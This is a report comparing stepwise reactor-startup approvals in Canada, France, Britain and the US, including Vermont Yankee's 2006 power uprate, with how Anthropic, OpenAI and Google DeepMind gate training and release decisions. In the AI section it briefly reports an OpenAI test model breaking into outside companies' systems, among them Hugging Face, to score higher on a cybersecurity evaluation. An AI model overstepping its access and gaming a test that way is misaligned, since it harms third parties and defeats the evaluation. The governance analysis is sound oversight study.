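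Jammal also found that OPG had met all the prerequisites for the 1% point. Meeting them can evidently include an agreement to finish some later. This bears on the fifth question about independence, who may change the criteria. OPG proposed the changes and CNSC decided on them, so the operator could not change the criteria alone. Even so, CNSC decided quickly and at a late stage, when refusing would have delayed a nearly finished reactor.

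CNSC has also postponed a requirement at the new reactor OPG is building next to the existing plant. Its construction license has three hold points, according to CNSC's *Decision by the Commission to authorize Ontario Power Generation Inc to construct* (2025). OPG must get consent before it installs the reactor building's foundation, before it installs the reactor vessel, and before it tests the plant without fuel. One commitment tied to the first hold point was to provide updated information on an alternative means of shutting down the reactor. By September 2025, CNSC had moved that commitment to the second hold point. That may be sensible, since a foundation does not depend on every detail of the shutdown system. Because a later hold point remained, OPG must still provide the information before it installs the reactor vessel.

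On February 2, 2026, the Ontario minister Stephen Lecce announced that Unit 4 was complete and would return to service four months early, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Ontario Delivers Darlington Refurbishment Project Ahead of Schedule and Under Budget* (2026). He expected the first power tests to begin on February 12. The announcement made a delay more embarrassing, and OPG had not yet asked to pass either of the two remaining hold points.

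Ontario's government owns OPG, but CNSC is a federal body, so Lecce had no authority over it. There is no evidence that his announcement influenced Jammal, but it shows the pressure a regulator may face when the operator's owner announces a date before the regulator has decided.

### France's approvals at Flamanville 3

In May 2024, the French nuclear regulator, then called ASN, authorized EDF to commission Flamanville 3 after nearly 600 inspections during construction, according to ASN (2024). The license allowed EDF to load fuel, but each of the three later steps needed its own approval.

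ASN's *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024) specifies what EDF had to submit each time. For the first chain reaction, EDF had to provide:

- the results of the startup tests so far, with any reservations about them
- a list of the tests and other work still to do
- evidence that the core as loaded met the safety requirements
- a list of unrepaired faults in safety-related equipment, with a deadline for each and a justification for waiting

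EDF also had to send the regulator its internal committee's report on the test results, so the regulator could read the committee's judgment before making its own. EDF sent the report on August 28, 2024, and its formal request two days later, according to ASN (2024).

The rules for Flamanville 3 also covered problems that appeared after approval. If EDF discovered a new fault that put the first chain reaction in doubt, it had to inform ASN and propose a repair. Once ASN told EDF that it considered the repair significant, the approval lapsed and EDF had to apply again. The same could happen if EDF later had to shut the reactor down to fix a fault found in the startup tests. Because the approval lapsed under these rules, ASN did not have to reverse its own decision.

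For the 25% step, EDF had to show that the core's monitoring and protection system was available and submit the results of physics tests at lower power. The 80% step required a broader account of the tests and any unrepaired faults. EDF had to submit a first version after testing at 60% power and update it after testing at 80%, so the regulator's staff could start their review early, as in Canada.

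EDF requested permission to pass 80% on December 2, 2025, revised the request on December 8 and completed it on December 11. The regulator agreed the next day. Its deputy director general signed the approval on behalf of its president, whereas the five commissioners had signed the original license. In France, as in Canada, the regulator's leaders make the main licensing decision and delegate later steps to senior staff.

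ASNR based its approval in *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025) partly on spot checks between 25% and 80% power. Spot checks are good at finding widespread carelessness but can easily miss a single serious fault. If inspectors examine 20 test records at random and 5% of all the records contain an error, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 18%. Inspectors can improve these odds by choosing the most important tests, but they still depend on the operator to find most of its own mistakes.

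In its report on 2024, the regulator, ASN, judged that the reactor had entered service under good safety conditions, but that the first months of operation showed that EDF needed to strengthen its oversight and control of operations. ASN published this criticism while EDF was still working toward full power.

Between approvals, EDF also had to update the regulator at least weekly until the reactor first reached full power. These updates covered the tests completed, the main events and any tests that had revealed faults. EDF had to inform the public and a local information committee at least monthly until the startup tests ended. ASN added the duty to inform the public after consulting people on a draft of the license. Canada publishes its consent letters, but they contain much less about how testing is going.

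### Britain's binding consents

British law distinguishes especially clearly between a regulator's hold points and an operator's own. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has six "primary powers", including consents, approvals and directions, under the standard conditions attached to every nuclear site license. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) marks where each power applies. When ONR uses these powers to create a hold point, the operator may not continue until ONR issues a formal consent.

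ONR can issue a consent to allow work that the operator has asked to do, or a direction, which can order the operator to stop something it is already doing.

### One finding for Vogtle

The United States took a different approach to Vogtle 3 and 4, the two reactors Southern Nuclear started in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. In 2012, the NRC issued a combined license for each reactor, covering construction and operation. Before Southern Nuclear could load fuel, the NRC had to make one more formal finding, that the company had built the plant as the license required. The NRC judged this by a long list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria written into the license.

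The NRC made this finding for Unit 3 on August 3, 2022, and for Unit 4 on July 28, 2023. Unit 3 had its first chain reaction in March 2023, seven months after its finding, and began commercial operation that July. The NRC therefore gave its last major approval before the reactor had produced any heat.

Southern Nuclear still had to complete the startup tests in order. The license required it to evaluate the results of each phase and notify the NRC in writing before moving from tests without a chain reaction to tests at up to 5% power, and again before starting the increase to full power. The company did not have to wait for a reply. It needed the NRC's agreement only to change the license, including the technical specifications that set the reactor's operating limits.

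| | Darlington 4 | Flamanville 3 | Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's consent to load fuel | Yes | Yes, in the commissioning license | Yes, in the final construction finding |
| Separate consent to start the chain reaction | Yes | Yes | No, notice only |
| Consent during the rise in power | At 1% and 35% | At 25% and 80% | No, notice before passing 5% |

NRC inspectors remained at Vogtle, and the agency could have ordered a shutdown if they had found a serious problem. But the reactor would continue unless the regulator intervened, whereas a French or Canadian operator cannot proceed until the regulator gives permission. The two systems may work equally well when a danger is obvious. When the evidence is unclear or inspectors are busy elsewhere, only the French and Canadian system makes the reactor wait.

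The American approach has a serious argument behind it. The NRC created the combined license in 1989 partly so that companies would not spend billions of dollars on a plant and then face a second full contest over whether they could run it. With fixed acceptance criteria, a company knows in advance what it has to prove, and the regulator has less room to invent new demands at the end.

But a regulator can keep the criteria fixed and still check the results at each step. The French license did this by listing in advance what EDF had to submit. The NRC has sometimes done something similar, as it did when it reviewed each power increase at Vermont Yankee in 2006.

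### Who controls the regulator?

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty adopted in 1994, requires each member country to keep its regulator effectively separate from any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. An official whose job is to get reactors built has a reason to overlook problems that would delay them.

Formally, CNSC meets this standard fairly well. When supporters of Darlington described the plant's economic benefits at the 2025 hearing, the CNSC commissioners replied that they had "no economic mandate." OPG, the plant's operator, does pay for its own regulation through fees that CNSC invoices each quarter, but regulations set those fees, so OPG cannot reward a lenient decision or switch regulators. A drug company that chooses and pays the members of its data monitoring committee has much more influence over them than OPG has over CNSC.

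Canada's government has nevertheless overridden its nuclear regulator. In late 2007, a research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, stayed shut because its operator had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply, which the regulator required. The reactor made much of the world's supply of medical isotopes, and hospitals ran short. In December, Parliament passed a law that let the reactor run for 120 days despite the regulator's position, and in January 2008 the government removed Linda Keen as president of the CNSC.

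Parliament had a reasonable case for acting, because patients needed the isotopes and CNSC had no mandate to weigh their needs against the risk from the reactor. Voters can also hold an elected legislature accountable for the result when it overrides a regulator openly, by passing a law. Removing the regulator's president a month later is harder to defend, because it may lead her successors to avoid unpopular decisions.

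In France, the state owns EDF and also appoints the five commissioners who head the regulator. The law tries to protect their independence by giving them six-year terms that cannot be renewed, so they have no reason to seek reappointment, and by dividing the appointments among the president of the republic and the presidents of the two houses of parliament. On January 1, 2025, the regulator, ASN, merged with IRSN, the institute that had given it technical advice, to form ASNR, as the Assemblée nationale records. Putting the experts and the decision-makers in one organization may speed up reviews, but it may also make it harder for outsiders to see when the decision-makers reject the experts' advice.

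### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

In Japan, the separation between regulating and promoting nuclear power existed mostly on paper before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, although the country had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety years earlier. Its main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Officials could move between the agency and the ministry during their careers.

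In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament to investigate the Fukushima accident called it "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electrical power. TEPCO did not complete the protective work, and the regulators did not force it to.

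The agency had the legal authority to demand more, so stronger powers alone would not have solved the problem. But it lacked expertise of its own and often relied on the industry's. The commission described the operators as having captured their regulator, shaping the rules and delaying new ones. A hold point administered by such an agency might have been legally binding but still stopped very little.

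In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the economy ministry. The commission's evidence shows how the conflict of interest worked in practice, with officials knowing about a specific danger and letting the operator put off dealing with it. The accident does not prove that separation prevents disasters, since other countries with weak separation have avoided them.

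### The 2025 executive orders

In 1974, the U.S. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation of commercial reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The promotional work eventually went to the Department of Energy.

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power, two of which changed this arrangement. The order on the NRC required the agency to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. It also required the agency to rewrite its regulations within the same period and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power. Congress had already required the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit those benefits.

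Canada's commissioners have ruled such considerations out of their own decisions. A country can reasonably want someone to weigh them, since a rule that keeps a safe reactor from running also has downsides. But if the safety regulator does the weighing, people outside the agency can't tell whether a reactor passed because it was safe enough or because the country wanted the electricity.

The following month, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. By law, a president may remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said he was given no cause. A fixed term offers commissioners little protection if the president can end it at will, and the agency's formal powers over operators don't change that.

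### Startup under the Department of Energy

The second order created a pilot program, under the Department of Energy's authority, for testing reactors outside the national laboratories. It set a goal of having at least three reactors reach criticality by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. In August 2025 the department selected 11 projects from 10 companies.

A company in the program does not need an NRC license to test its reactor. The department reviews the company's safety analysis and readiness to operate, and the department's own officials authorize the startup. A company that later wants to sell electricity still needs an NRC license. However, the order on the NRC calls for a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, so the department's judgment may carry over into the commercial license.

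In November 2025, Valar Atomics, one of the selected companies, announced that a test core had reached criticality. The company ran the test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, using the laboratory's equipment in Nevada, and the core produced almost no heat. This physics experiment did not require anyone to authorize a rise to power in the company's own reactor.

Supporters of the program argue that the NRC designed its process for large commercial plants and that the process is too slow and expensive for small experimental reactors. According to the order on the NRC, only two reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The Energy Department also has decades of experience with test reactors at its own laboratories, and a small reactor contains far less radioactive material than a plant like Vogtle. Companies can learn things from running a test reactor that they could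 not learn from analysis alone.

These are good reasons for a lighter review of small reactors, but not for letting the department that wants the reactors to start by a certain date decide whether they are ready. The department selects the projects, is responsible for meeting the goal and authorizes the startups, so a refusal would count as its own failure. Critics, including Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, have argued that the orders weaken independent oversight and put speed ahead of safety.

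The department also controls the criteria. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had rewritten many of its internal safety and security orders for the program and shared them with the companies before making them public. An agency may have good reasons to simplify old rules, but companies were already preparing to meet the new ones before outsiders could compare the two.

The department could answer much of this criticism without sending the test reactors to the NRC. It already has an office that assesses safety independently of the programs it reviews. Someone from that office, with no responsibility for the program's deadline, could sign each startup authorization instead of the person who promised the reactor by July 4. The department could also publish the safety analysis before each authorization. The office would still answer to the Secretary of Energy, so this would fall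 short of the separation that Congress made in 1974.

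## How did step-by-step authorization work at Vermont Yankee in 2006?

In spring 2006, the Vermont Yankee plant raised its reactor to 120% of its original power in stages while NRC staff reviewed the data. Readings reached a preset limit three times. Each time, the operator, Entergy, stopped and reassessed the limit, NRC staff reviewed its reasoning, and the power increase continued. The stops worked as planned, but Entergy, which wanted the extra power, was also the one that argued for moving the limit.

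### Why the steam dryer was the worry

Vermont Yankee was a boiling-water reactor, so the steam that drove its turbine came straight from the reactor vessel. A steam dryer at the top of the vessel first removed water droplets. Higher power sends more steam through the pipes, and pressure waves in the steam can shake the dryer until it cracks from fatigue, the damage caused by millions of small, repeated stresses. The dryer has no safety function, but Entergy acknowledged in its *Technical Specification Proposed Change No. 263* (2005) that it must stay in one piece because loose parts might hit safety equipment.

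Quad Cities in Illinois was the only American plant where running at higher power had severely damaged the original dryers. Wamser (2012), in *Technical Specifications Proposed Change 296, Supplement 1*, a letter from Entergy to the NRC, describes failures of this type, in which cracks went right through the dryer's outer hood and internal braces broke off. Exelon, which ran Quad Cities, installed stronger dryers in 2005, but vibration then damaged relief valves. According to Reyes (2006), in *Status Report on Power Uprates*, Exelon concluded that the valves were damaged because nobody had dealt with the source of the vibration.

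Entergy strengthened Vermont Yankee's dryer in 2004, replacing half-inch plates with one-inch plates and removing the internal braces. NRC staff still found Entergy's first stress analysis inadequate. The analysis used loads from dryers at other plants, and it overestimated the stress so much that it needed a correction to account for the dryer still being intact. Entergy then redid the analysis with measurements from Vermont Yankee's own steam pipes.

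On March 2, 2006, the NRC approved an increase in Vermont Yankee's heat output from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts thermal. The staff had spent more than 11,000 hours on the application, making it the agency's most extensive review of a power increase up to then, according to NRC (2006).

### Two limits and a timetable

The NRC engineer responsible for reviewing the dryer summarized Entergy's test procedure in a memo, Manoly (2006), in *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power*. It set four rules:

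- Power could rise by at most 16 megawatts an hour.
- Entergy had to check the dryer data every hour.
- It had to hold power steady for 4 hours after every 40 megawatts, or 2.5% of original power.
- It had to hold for 96 hours after every 80 megawatts, or 5%, to inspect the plant and analyze the dryer, with NRC staff reviewing the analysis.

The dryer had no sensors, so engineers could not measure its stress directly. Instead, they used strain gauges on the four main steam lines to detect pressure fluctuations. One computer model converted those readings into pressure on the dryer, and a second converted the pressure into stress in the metal. Engineers then worked backward from the fatigue limit in the industry's design code, 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi), to draw a curve of the highest acceptable strain at each vibration frequency.

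Entergy used two such curves. If a reading reached Level 2, set at 80% of the fatigue limit, Entergy had to suspend the ascent until an engineering evaluation justified continuing. If a reading reached Level 1, set at the fatigue limit, Entergy had to lower power until the reading fell below the curve. Level 2 gave engineers time to investigate while the calculated stress was still acceptable, and they could keep the reactor at the same power in the meantime.

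Under the rules, the ascent also had to take at least 324 hours, or 13.5 days. Raising power by 319 megawatts at 16 megawatts an hour takes about 20 hours. The short holds at 102.5, 107.5, 112.5 and 117.5% of original power add 16 hours, and the long holds at 105, 110 and 115% add 288.

The license itself set a slightly slower schedule. The amendment in Ennis (2006), *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*, required Entergy to collect data for 24 hours at each of the three main plateaus, send the NRC its evaluation, and then wait 96 hours after the agency's project manager confirmed receipt. Even if Entergy finished each evaluation within the first 24 hours, this adds three days and brings the minimum to 16.5 days. Entergy had earlier offered to hold for at least 168 hours at each plateau, which would have raised the minimum to 22.5 days.

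### Sixty-two days instead of sixteen

The power increase took 62 days. The dates below come from Manoly's memo, Manoly's second *Staff Technical Basis* memo (2006), Reyes's status report and a letter from the NRC to Massachusetts legislators.

| Date in 2006 | Share of original power | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 100% | Entergy begins the ascent |
| March 5 | 105% | Entergy reports that one steam line has reached Level 2 |
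| March 26 | 105% | Entergy submits its evaluation and a new limit curve |
| March 31 | 105% | NRC staff do not object to 110% |
| April 6 | 112.5% | The same steam line reaches Level 2 again |
| April 20 | 112.5% | Entergy submits a second evaluation and new curves |
| April 21 | 112.5% | NRC staff do not object to 115% |
| April 25 | 115% | NRC clears the ascent to 120% |
| Before May 5 | 117.5% | Readings reach limits on strain and moisture |
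| May 5 | 120% | The reactor reaches its new full power |

The first two stops took up 41 of the 62 days. Entergy spent 35 of those days on its evaluations, and the staff took the other six to respond, five at the first stop and one at the second. The staff could respond quickly because they had been examining the data since each stop began, and had discussed it with Entergy by telephone during the second stop.

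Waiting was fairly cheap compared with the project. State officials estimated that Entergy had invested $60 million in the upgrade and would earn about $20 million a year from the extra power, according to Vermont Guardian's *Entergy says it's ready to power boost at Vermont Yankee* (2006). That is about $55,000 a day, so the two stops cost at most about $2.2 million in profit. The actual loss was lower because the plant could already sell some of the extra power while it waited.

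The second stop shows why a review at each plateau was not enough. After the reactor reached 110% with readings inside the limits, the staff reviewed the data and did not object to an increase to 115%. Entergy then had to stop halfway, at 112.5%, because of the Level 2 limit. Without a limit that applied between plateaus, Entergy could have continued based on a review of data from a lower power.

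At 117.5% power, the strain gauge readings reached a limit for the third time. The moisture in the steam, which operators watched because a damaged dryer lets more water through, also reached its limit. After the staff reviewed the data and Entergy's stress analysis and reassessment of the limits, the reactor reached 120% on May 5. Three days later, Entergy successfully completed a test the license required, in which it shut off one of the pumps that help supply the reactor with water.

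### Moving the limit after reaching it

The day after the NRC confirmed the first stop, a local newspaper article, *Feds put Vermont Yankee uprate on hold due to excess vibration* (Casa, 2006), reported a prediction from Ray Shadis, an adviser to the antinuclear New England Coalition. He expected the engineers to "once again sharpen their pencils" and conclude that the plant could continue. Entergy did recalculate the limit, and the plant continued. Whether that was a fault in the process depends on which limit Entergy changed.

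The fatigue limit stayed at 13,600 psi throughout. Entergy changed the curve that converted this limit into strain on the steam pipes, which included an allowance for errors in the model and the instruments. In a simplified example, if engineers think the true stress could be 50% higher than their model predicts, they should stop when it predicts about 9,070 psi, because 9,070 times 1.5 is about 13,600. If better measurements cut the possible error to 20%, they can safely go to a predicted stress of about 11,330 psi.

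In March Entergy recalculated the stress on the dryer using an improved model, more precise instruments and the data it had just collected at 105%. At the most heavily stressed part, its two methods attributed 2,321 psi to acoustic pressure and 599 psi to steam flow. Even their sum is only about 21% of the fatigue limit, although the reading had reached a curve meant to represent 80%. The main reason for the difference is probably that a peak at a single frequency in any one of the four steam lines was enough to reach the curve, while the stress depended on vibration at every frequency in all four. The original curve also included a larger allowance for error.

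The staff, with help from consultants at Argonne National Laboratory, accepted the new curve for the step to 110%. They checked how much stress it would permit if readings rose to the new Level 1 in all four steam lines at once. The answer was 9,866 psi, which Manoly described as "about 40% less" than the fatigue limit. It is actually 27% less:

(13,600 − 9,866) ÷ 13,600 = 0.27

He may have divided the difference by 9,866 instead, which gives 38%. The memo gives both stresses, so readers can find the error by redoing the calculation. The error did not make the new curve unsafe, but it makes the two memos misleading when read together. In April the corresponding stress was 9,514 psi, which Manoly correctly described as about 30% less than the limit. A reader would think the margin had shrunk from 40% to 30%, when it had grown from 27% to 30%.

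The staff also compared the new curve with readings from Quad Cities Unit 2, the only operating American reactor of this type with sensors on its dryer. Vermont Yankee's Level 1 curve was well below the Quad Cities readings at high frequencies. It was above them in parts of the low-frequency range, so the staff promised to make sure that Entergy watched those frequencies closely. This was a weak point in the comparison because, according to Wamser's letter, low-frequency vibration, below 50 cycles a second, caused the earlier dryer failures. The higher limit gave less protection there, though it does not mean that Vermont Yankee's own readings were high.

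News from Quad Cities complicated the decision. Exelon had just found a crack in the skirt (the lower part) of the new Unit 2 dryer and did not yet know the cause. NRC staff let Vermont Yankee continue because the calculated stress in the skirt of its dryer was below 1,000 psi. Exelon later blamed the crack on excessive stress during the dryer's installation.

In its April revision, Entergy raised its estimate of one error in the model from 15% to 25%, which lowered the curve at most frequencies. But the revision also raised the curve at the frequencies where the plant was vibrating, including the peak at 143 cycles a second that had caused the stop. The staff accepted the higher peaks because they contributed little to the total stress. That is a sound engineering reason, but such a change still needs an outside check, because Entergy raised the curve exactly where its readings had reached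 the limit.

That check was possible partly because Entergy had to give the NRC the original curve, and its method for updating it, before the ascent began. The license also required Entergy to redraw the curve from new data if readings challenged it, so the staff could compare the old and new curves and ask what had changed. It also helped that the staff cleared only the next step each time. In March they were still reviewing the model's error estimates for use at other plants, and Entergy increased one of those estimates less than four weeks later.

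People outside the NRC could check much less. Entergy had classified the entire report on its method for calculating pressure loads on the dryer as proprietary, and the agency removed confidential material from its public safety evaluation. Outsiders could find Manoly's percentage error, but they could not test the model that produced the 9,866 figure.

### A promise to stop, and a license that said wait

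The license did not require NRC consent at each plateau, unlike the formal hold points in Canada and France. Entergy had to send the NRC its evaluation and wait 96 hours after the NRC confirmed receipt, and could then raise power without a reply. If a reading exceeded the limit curve, Entergy had to lower power, resolve the uncertainties and document that the dryer was sound. It had to send the NRC this documentation before raising power again, but did not have to wait for an answer.

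The staff's power to object rested on a separate, formal commitment by Entergy not to go past a hold point if the staff found a safety concern in the data. The NRC expects operators to keep such commitments, but breaking one does not in itself violate the license. If Entergy had gone ahead over an objection, the agency would have had to issue an order to stop it. Nobody tested this at Vermont Yankee, because Entergy waited for an answer at each of the first two hold points.

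The license was stricter about the criteria. Entergy needed prior NRC approval to loosen the Level 1 criteria or the method behind the stress calculations, or to make the plateaus larger than about 80 megawatts. Whether the new curves fell under this rule is debatable. They allowed higher readings and, in March, came from a revised model, which suggests that they did. But the license also required Entergy to redraw the curve when readings challenged it, and the fatigue limit behind Level 1 had not changed. The license did not make clear whether the NRC had to give approval or simply raise no objection. Manoly recorded only that the staff "did not object", while the NRC told the legislators in its letter that it had "approved" the final step.

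Another condition required Entergy to return the reactor to its original power if it had not resolved the uncertainties in the dryer analysis by May 31, 90 days after the license amendment. This put the burden more firmly on Entergy, because the NRC would not have needed to prove that the dryer was in danger.

Opponents of the increase had no part in these decisions. Vermont's Department of Public Service and the New England Coalition had won the right to a hearing in 2004, but the NRC staff issued the amendment before it took place. The law allowed this if the change involved "no significant hazards consideration." Jaczko, one of the NRC's five commissioners, argued in *Vermont Yankee's Extended Power Uprate License Amendment* (2006) that Congress had meant this test as a quick screen for uncontroversial changes. The staff had reached their finding at Vermont Yankee only after a full safety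 evaluation, and had attached numerous conditions.

Jaczko had agreed on March 3 not to suspend the amendment while the hearing was pending, but five days later he asked his colleagues to suspend it. *COMGBJ-06-0002* (Vietti-Cook, 2006) reports that they rejected his proposals on May 25. The reactor had been at full power for almost three weeks by then. At the time, the NRC expected to hold the hearing in September or October.

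### What inspectors found in the dryer afterward

Entergy inspected the whole dryer in 2007, 2008 and 2010, and part of it in 2011. It reported no fatigue cracks, no growth in known cracks and no cracks in the parts it had replaced. This fits the staff's judgment that the stresses were low.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The most important crack, in a drainage channel, measured about 12 inches in 2004 and 15 inches in 2008. Entergy attributed the difference to better inspection equipment and the crack itself to corrosion. One evaluation had found that fatigue could start to extend the crack once it reached 15.6 inches, so the margin was about half an inch. In 2010 inspectors saw that the crack turned a corner and ran intermittently for almost another 10 inches. Entergy judged that this section was also old, because part of it was visible in earlier images.

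Small welds that kept three of the dryer's leveling screws from turning had also cracked. *Steam Dryer Call* (Couture, 2012), an email with a draft of Entergy's account, attributed the cracks to impacts while the reactor was running. Entergy considered the welds structurally unimportant.

Entergy compiled these results to support a request for fewer inspections. It first asked to inspect the dryer at every seventh refueling, but NRC staff replied that the technical justification was insufficient. Entergy then proposed every third refueling.

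## Who can stop the next step at an AI company today?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives and internal committees decide whether to take the next scaling step. Outside evaluators examine some models and can publish criticism, but they cannot block anything. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require a company to get an outsider's consent first. The bodies closest to having a veto are a committee of OpenAI's board, which can halt a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval the company needs in one situation.

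### Which decisions have a gate

A company makes at least four decisions about a new model: whether to start training it, keep training it, let staff use it, and release it. The public mostly sees the release, but a model can cause harm before then. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

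The table shows the main gates in the companies' own frameworks. "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's names for two levels of dangerous capability. A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | No general gate | No general gate | No general gate |
| Continue training | Executives' judgment | Safeguards required at Critical | No general gate |
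| Use internally | Internal review, and a 14-day wait before some research | Safeguards required at Critical | Safety case for large rollouts above certain capability levels |
| Release | Chief executive and safety officer decide | Safeguards required at High, and leadership decides | An internal forum approves |

AI companies' checks get stronger as a model nears release. Canada's nuclear regulator starts earlier, with a hold point before any fuel enters a rebuilt reactor. By the time an AI company reviews a finished model, part of the hazard already exists, because a thief could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and staff could use it.

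Companies sometimes stop training on their own initiative. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution and that no security incident had prompted it, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

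These delays show that a stop before or during training is practical. But the same executives who called each stop can also end it.

### Anthropic: two executives, a board and a trust

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans may proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after deciding.

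Anthropic created the Trust as a check on commercial pressure. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and it can elect a majority of the board. Under the policy, the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

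A second approval makes sense there, since a company with close competitors could use that argument to justify almost any step. But the executives control the report, so they have much of the say over how large a role the argument plays. If they justify a decision on other grounds, they don't need the Trust's approval.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the version log in Anthropic (2026). It also comments publicly on the company's progress in the annual public benefit report, Anthropic (2026). These powers help the Trust learn about a problem, but to stop a step it would generally have to work through the directors it elects. Those directors could replace the chief executive to delay a training run, but that would be drastic.

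Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a separate review that takes place before staff start using a model. Outsiders may learn about the risks later, because the policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analyzed in public.

In November 2026, Amodei added an experimental 14-day wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will hold off using it for research that makes future models more capable. The waits at Vermont Yankee were only 96 hours, but the NRC's staff used them to read the operator's data and could object. Anthropic's wait will be more useful if somebody tests the model during the two weeks and has the power to extend the wait.

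The policy requires Anthropic to get at least one full external review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, so doubling the rate would fit two years of gains into one and make training 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

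On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true. But the duty to get an external review applies to reports on highly capable models, so it is unclear whether the broader finding in the filing triggers it, and Anthropic interprets the rule itself.

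### The promise to pause, and why Anthropic dropped it

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic replaced this promise on February 24, 2026.

In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It said that if one developer paused while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also said that fixed lists of required safeguards had proved too rigid. A board member described the old approach as tying the company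 to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases. The first is if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case.

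Neither condition is likely to hold often. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and proving that every competitor is careful would require information that they keep secret. Anthropic also decides whether each condition is met.

The commentator Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Others asked why any company would make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

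Anthropic's argument is strong against a long pause by one company but weaker against short delays, as the company showed nine months later when it put off pretraining by six weeks. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit. Unlike a stopping rule, that freedom gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

By June 2026, Anthropic was arguing for a coordinated pause instead. The pause would need agreement among several well-resourced companies, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

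### OpenAI: an advisory group and a board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group is in a similar position to a plant operations review committee.

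OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before a model with High capability is deployed. A model that reaches Critical capability needs them during development too, even if the company has no plans to release it. This requirement can halt further training, but only after tests have shown that the model is extremely dangerous.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. It comes closer to having a veto than anything at the other two companies, because its members are directors who do not build the models. But it still depends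 on management to tell it about a problem in time.

OpenAI can also change the test. Fortune (2025) reported that under its framework OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Before that, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk." In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI was deciding on the new rules while its largest reinforcement learning run was pending, though the old rules may well have been out of date.

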